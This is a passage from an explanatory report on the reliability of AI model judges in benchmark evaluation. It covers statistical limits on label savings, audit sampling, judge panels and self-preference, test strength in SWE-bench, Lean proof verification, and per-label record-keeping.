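Developers often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that high agreement does not guarantee a correct ranking. A judge that agrees with the truth 95% of the time can still overrate one model by five points and underrate another by five, so its raw scores are certain to rank two models correctly only if the models' true scores differ by more than ten points.

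A judge whose answers serve as the key tends to underrate better models and can completely reverse their ranking. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 yes/no questions. Model A gets the same 80 right plus five more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus ten more. Each extra correct answer contradicts the key, so A scores 95 and B scores 90. Real models rarely keep all of a judge's correct answers and add more, but the ranking can still suffer. Llama 3 70B was 79% accurate on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and using its answers as the key badly scrambled the ranking of the top ten models.

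Human labels can fix the bias, and Dorner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, using a judge cannot reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Their proof assumes that scores and verdicts are yes or no, that the answers that humans label are a random sample, and that the correction is unbiased and uses only the scores and verdicts, not the content of the questions. It also assumes that the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test. Then 100 human labels plus any number of verdicts are no more useful than 200 human labels alone.

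Suppose, for example, that a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge misgrades 10% of the model's answers. To correct for the judge's errors, evaluators have to measure how often they occur. They are as common as the model's own errors, so measuring their rate is about as hard as measuring the model's error rate directly. How much the judge helps then depends on which mistakes it makes.

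| The judge's mistakes, per 100 answers | What 100 human labels are worth with its help |
|---|---|
| Fails ten good answers, catches every bad one | 180 |
| Fails five good answers, passes five bad ones | 125 |
| Passes all ten bad answers | 100 |

All three judges are right 90% of the time. The third passes everything, so it provides no information, and it is the only one whose mistakes coincide perfectly with the model's.

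In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chat answers, the gain stayed below a factor of two, and often well below it, particularly on MMLU. The exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain slightly exceeded a factor of two for the weaker Llama 3 70B but not for the stronger Claude 3.5. Earlier studies of prediction-powered inference had rarely found a gain above 50%.

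These models are old, but better judges won't remove the limit, because it depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the model under test. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can save up to three-quarters of the labels, so the method is more promising for weak models and for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The saving may be smaller, though. In the audit of 400 answers, the judge was right 89% of the time and the model 74%, so the factor-of-two limit doesn't apply, but even unlimited verdicts from the judge would make the 400 labels only as informative as about 790.

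Halving the cost of expert labels is useful, but close comparisons still require many labels. For a standard error of one point on the difference between two models like the one in that example, evaluators would need to audit about 3,000 answers from each, assuming separate samples and 10,000 judged answers per model. Without the judge, they would need about 3,800 from each.

### Choosing which answers to audit

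An audit must choose items at random, but it doesn't have to give every item the same chance of selection. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) requires only that researchers know each item's chance and that it is never zero. Its method, design-based supervised learning, is meant for social scientists who use a model to label thousands of documents and then study how the labels relate to other variables, such as whether one party's supporters post more hate speech.

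Label errors can distort such a study even when they are few. In one simulation, the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

The method first trains a program to predict the expert's label from the model's label and other facts about the document. If an expert has labeled the document, the method then adds to the prediction the difference between the expert's label and the prediction, divided by the document's chance of being selected for an expert check. Suppose ten documents contain no hate speech, but the program predicts 0.8 for each, and each had a one-in-ten chance of selection. An expert checks one and labels it 0. Its value becomes 0.8 + (0 − 0.8)/0.1 = −7.2, while the other nine keep 0.8. A value of −7.2 makes no sense for a single document, but the ten values now average zero, which is correct. If the expert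 had checked a different number of documents, the average would be wrong, but these errors cancel out over many samples. To keep the prediction independent of the expert's label, the method always scores a document with a program trained on other documents.

Egami and colleagues tested this on 18 datasets. In one, a model labeled misinformation with 78% accuracy, and estimating the share of misinformation directly from its labels gave an error of nine points. With 100 expert labels, the method removed the bias and had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. In a hate-speech dataset where the model was only 36% accurate, the typical error was 3.6 points with the method and 3.7 without it. The correction protects researchers from a bad model's bias, but it adds little precision when the model's labels contain little information.

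Giving transcripts unequal chances of review is particularly useful for rare behavior. In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, a grader flagged 575, of which 80 were real cases of misbehavior, and missed 20 others. If reviewers read only the flagged transcripts, the rest have no chance of selection, and no correction can recover the missing cases. Suppose reviewers also read a random 5% of the unflagged transcripts, about 470, and count each case they find there as 20. They will find one on average, so the average estimate is the correct 100 cases. The estimate is no longer too low on average, but its standard error is about 20 cases, and more than a third of the time reviewers will find none of the missed cases.

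### What no correction can repair

All of these methods assume that the human labels are correct and that the audit is a fair sample. If either assumption is wrong, the formulas still produce an estimate and a confidence interval, with no sign of the error.

An audit stops being random if people label the answers that are quickest to check or skip the ones they can't decide. Suppose the judge overstates the score by seven points overall but by only two on clear-cut answers. An audit of clear-cut answers would correct a score of 82% to 80% instead of 75%. Skipping answers may be hard to avoid in fields with many doubtful cases. The radiology panel that graded knee x-rays couldn't classify 23 of 50, and geneticists cannot label a random sample of variants when so many are of uncertain significance.

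The evaluators also shouldn't use the audited answers to improve the judge. If they rewrite its instructions until it agrees with people on those 400 answers, it will probably look more accurate there than it is on the other 10,000, and the correction will be too small.

Human labels that a model has influenced are worse, because they make the result look more reliable. Suppose the people auditing the 400 answers see the judge's verdicts first, anchor on them, and approve half of the judge's 44 mistakes. They pass 77.5% of the answers instead of 74%, and the estimate rises from 75% to 78.5%. Since they disagree with the judge less often, the standard error falls from 0.017 to 0.012. The 95% interval runs from about 76% to 81% and no longer contains the original estimate of 75%.

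Sometimes a model makes the reference labels itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of automated code review, checked its judge on 54 directories of code. People had scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those people had scored the other 39. The paper lists this as a weakness because most of its agreement figures measure how well one model agrees with another, and all its models come from one family. Applying Rogan-Gladen or prediction-powered inference to such labels would correct the judge's score toward the labelling model's scores.

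Blind labels from people have a similar limit if people and the judge miss the same errors, such as a wrong dose that the grading criteria don't mention. Their labels then agree in the audit, so the correction leaves the error in the score.

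## Which evaluation designs keep a model out of its own answer key?

Evaluators can design the test so that a model has fewer ways to influence the result, rather than correcting a judge's bias afterward. The easiest change is to use more than one judge.

### Judges from other developers

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at the AI company Cohere made an early case for panels of judges in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). They pooled the verdicts of three small models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, the panel's chance-corrected agreement with human annotators was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4, then the usual judge. GPT-4 also cost at least seven times as much. On a set of harder questions, models' scores were most inflated when they judged themselves, and pooling reduced this inflation.

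GPT-4 did poorly partly because of its instructions. Telling it not to overthink raised its agreement on the first set from 0.63 to 0.73. Haiku alone also slightly outperformed the panel on the third set.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, then applied a formula from survey statistics:

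effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. In this case *φ* was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, less than one such item would have been expected.

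The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though an evaluator needs human labels to identify the best judge. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the errors the judges shared may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only two votes when it chose the better of two answers.

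Adding judges doesn't help much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were still worth only about two votes by the same measure. Replacing one or two of the strongest judges in small panels with weaker ones that made different mistakes worked better, raising accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. *CoEval* (2026), which presents a system for ranking models with panels, likewise reports that a panel's composition matters more than its size.

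Panels also reduce favoritism without removing it. If one of three judges gives models from its own family six extra points, the panel's average gives them two. If all three judges do this and three contestants each share a family with a different judge, each contestant gains two points and the comparison among them is unaffected. A fourth contestant from another family is then at a two-point disadvantage.

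In *Who Judges Matters*, judges from all four model families tested favored models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, although none graded its own output. Adding a judge from the same family as one of the competing models changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. Some of those changes may have little to do with favoritism, because the judges picked a different winner 55% of the time when the order of the two answers was reversed.

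Judges' bias toward their own answers is hard to predict. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical study, all eight judges favored their own answers, ranking them 1.22 places higher on average than the other judges did. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with judges from three companies, only Google's showed clear self-preference.

Evaluators can exclude any judge related to the model being evaluated, but different models may then have different judges, some stricter than others. Excluding related judges also doesn't prevent mistakes that unrelated models share. *JuryProbe* (2026) therefore treats agreement among a panel of judges as a possible warning sign and checks risky approvals separately against evidence.

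### Running the code

For some tasks, evaluators can run a program and compare its output with the correct output instead of relying on a judge's opinion. In SWE-bench, the best-known test of this kind, a model must fix code in response to real bug reports from open-source projects. A fix succeeds if it passes hidden tests, most of which the project's own programmers wrote. Experts vetted 500 of the SWE-bench tasks to make SWE-bench Verified.

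A familiar style cannot help a model pass a unit test, but the test may check too little. In one task, a password had to be converted to text before use. The hidden test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 fixes without the conversion passed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and reran the fixes from the top 30 systems. Of 11,041 fixes that had passed, 2,184 (about 20%) now failed. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. *UTBoost* (2025) had earlier found only 169 wrongly passed fixes in the same benchmark, but correcting them still changed 24% of the rankings.

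A language model wrote the stronger tests with access to the original fix, so some of them might favor patches that resemble that fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues found this problem in 53 tasks and revised or removed the tests before their main evaluation. The 20% figure is right only if the remaining tests accept every valid solution.

Tests can also be too strict. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed. They found serious flaws in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%). One hidden test required a function named `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentioned that name. Because the audit covered only tasks that the model often failed, it was unlikely to find tests that were too lax.

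OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, yet the best model had passed 80.3% of all 731. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

Lax tests could explain most of those passes. The engineers named lax tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while a parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, put the figure at 4.1%. The agents caught less of the flaw that most directly inflates scores. This may be a shared error, since a model that overlooks a requirement when fixing code may also overlook it when checking the tests, but OpenAI did not examine the cause.

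### When the model writes the tests

Writing good tests is slow, so developers increasingly leave it to models. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) studied the effect of having one model write both the program and its tests. The researchers had five models attempt programming tasks, kept faulty programs whose faults were hard to detect, and asked for tests. Tests written before any code caught 25% of the faults. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14%, because the model tended to assume that the program's behavior was correct. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help.

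*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports the same tendency. A useful test should fail on the faulty code and pass on the corrected version, but only 3% of the tests that models wrote from faulty code did both.

Model-written tests can still be better than human-written ones. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), model-written tests caught 69% of 29 real bugs, while general-purpose human-written tests caught 17%. The comparison may be unfair to the human-written tests, since the bugs in a project's records may be ones that its existing tests missed. A sensible rule is to have a person or an unrelated model write the tests from the task description before any code exists.

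Models can also influence which tasks stay in a benchmark. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark of test-writing ability, began with 1,144 tasks and kept 619. A model removed tasks whose original tests it classified as weak or too specific, and another filter removed tasks that were easy for current systems.

### Checking a proof

Mathematics allows a stricter check. In the programming language Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Whether the kernel accepts a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds.

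In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, his employer's model (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026). Nobody could have read the whole proof in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers accepted the proof. Some of the checkers were by outside programmers and in different programming languages, and using several guards against a fault in any one of them.

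*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists checks that Sutherland ran with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude only operated the checkers, so its involvement is not a reason to distrust the result, as it would be if a model had judged the proof. Others could rerun the checkers and get the same answer. One independent checker took about 28 minutes to process the full proof.

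The weak point is the statement, because the kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement as coded, which may differ from what the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a careless version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would make the theorem impossible to prove, but a mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous because the proof would pass. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

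For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. The statement of another theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, is less secure. It depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and according to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked the hardest of them. The best evidence that the statement is correct is that an AI system proved it, which is circular.

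Medical advice and summaries have no such check, and even in mathematics a proof cannot show whether a result is interesting.

### Questions that have no answer yet

A model may pass a sound test because it has seen the solutions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Evaluators can prevent this by asking questions whose answers did not exist when the model was trained.

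Forecasting questions keep a model out of its own answer key most completely. The model states the probability of an event, and once the outcome is known, evaluators can score the forecast by the squared difference between the two. A model that gives a river an 80% chance of flooding by March scores 0.04 if the river floods by then and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Nobody has to judge the answer if the question names a measurement, such as the water level at a particular gauge. A question such as "Will the talks succeed?" requires someone to judge the outcome, and a related model might end up doing so.

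Regularly refreshed benchmarks apply the same idea to other tasks, for example by drawing on recent bug reports. They prevent training overlap only if the questions are newer than each model's training data and the model cannot look up the answers. If a model judge favors related models, it will still favor them on new questions. Newer labels can even be less independent of model outputs, as geneticists found when laboratories began giving predictors more weight.

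The main drawback is the delay, because developers may have replaced the models by the time enough events have occurred. Each new set of questions may also be harder or easier than the last, so models can be compared fairly only if they all answer the same set. Fifty questions about one election provide much less information than 50 about unrelated events, because a single surprise can decide most of the election questions.

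### Small private tests with blind labels

People can write new questions, keep them private, and label them without seeing any model's answer. This blocks more of the ways model outputs can influence the labels than any other design, but it requires expert time. OpenAI calls the approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary" and cites its own GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the work.

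The audit of SWE-Bench Pro shows how to combine blind labels with model assistance. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and formed their own judgment before seeing the automated analysis, which they could then use as supporting evidence. Evaluators who keep both the first and final judgments can measure how much the analysis changed reviewers' judgments. However, the engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, not the other 445.

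Two blind labels per item are worth the extra cost because they show how uncertain the answer key is. In *Who Judges Matters*, researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The two researchers whose labels the study kept agreed on only 266 pairs. A single label per pair would have hidden this disagreement. Keeping only the pairs on which people agree makes the labels more reliable, but here it removes about a third of the test, probably the hardest third.

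Small tests also cannot separate close competitors. Suppose two models answer the same 400 questions, and on 10% of them one model is right and the other wrong. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.10/400), or 1.6 percentage points, so a lead of less than about three points could easily be chance. Evaluators can use a small private test to check whether a larger, cheaper one is misleading, and use its human labels for a statistical correction.

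Outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes, and blind labelers can still share a model's errors.

### Records of how each label was made

Most evaluators will keep using models somewhere in the process, so outsiders need to know where. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for reporting how a model judge was used. Its 45 questions are split across five cards, which cover the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final setup and the evaluation of the judge. Users report the judge's family, version, size and date of access, the full prompts, and whether it was used alone, in a panel or alongside people. They also report which other models and prompts they tried, since someone who tries ten judges can pick the one with the most convenient result.

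With a completed set of cards, a reader could see that a judge model and the model it evaluates come from the same company, and perhaps rerun the judge. But the cards describe the process as a whole and don't require a record for each label, so a reader could learn that people corrected a model's suggestions but not which labels started as suggestions.

A record of how each label was made would let an outsider recalculate the scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 items. Annotators labeled 700 of them blind. They labeled the other 300, chosen at random, after seeing model A's answers, and kept 270 of those answers as the labels.

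| | 700 blind labels | 300 labels with A's suggestions | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 90% | 83.0% |
| Model B | 82% | 81% | 81.7% |

Model A leads on the full test, but model B leads on the blind labels. B did about equally well on both groups, so the suggested items were evidently not much easier. Without the records, an outsider would see only the last column.

Records of each judge's verdicts are useful in the same way. The repository for the study of 32 judges contains the judges' final votes, so anyone can remove a judge and recalculate the result. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it grades. Outsiders could do this if evaluators published the judge's verdicts alongside human labels.

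It is harder to record whether a label would stand without the model. Geneticists can work this out from the ClinGen panels' records, but an annotator who has seen the model's suggestion cannot reliably say what they would have answered without it. Evaluators have to collect the annotator's answer before showing the suggestion, or have someone else label a random sample of the items without seeing it.

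The records also need to include discarded items, and they depend on annotators being honest about their use of chatbots.

The table compares how well each design closes the different routes.

| Design | Training overlap | Model influence on labels | Model selection of items | Grading by a related model | Shared errors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges from other developers | No | No | No | Mostly, if no judge has a relative in the test | Slightly | Extra model calls |
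| Execution or proof | No | Yes, if people write the tests or statement | No | Yes | Only if the tests or statement are sound | Checking the tests or statement |
| Answers that appear later | Yes | Yes, if a measurement settles the answer | No | Only if a measurement settles the answer | Only if a measurement settles the answer | Waiting |
| Private questions, blind human labels | Mostly | Yes | Yes, if people choose the items | Yes, if people also grade | No | Expert time, little outside scrutiny |
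| Records for each label | No | Makes it measurable | Makes it measurable, if discarded items are included | Makes it measurable | No | Record-keeping |
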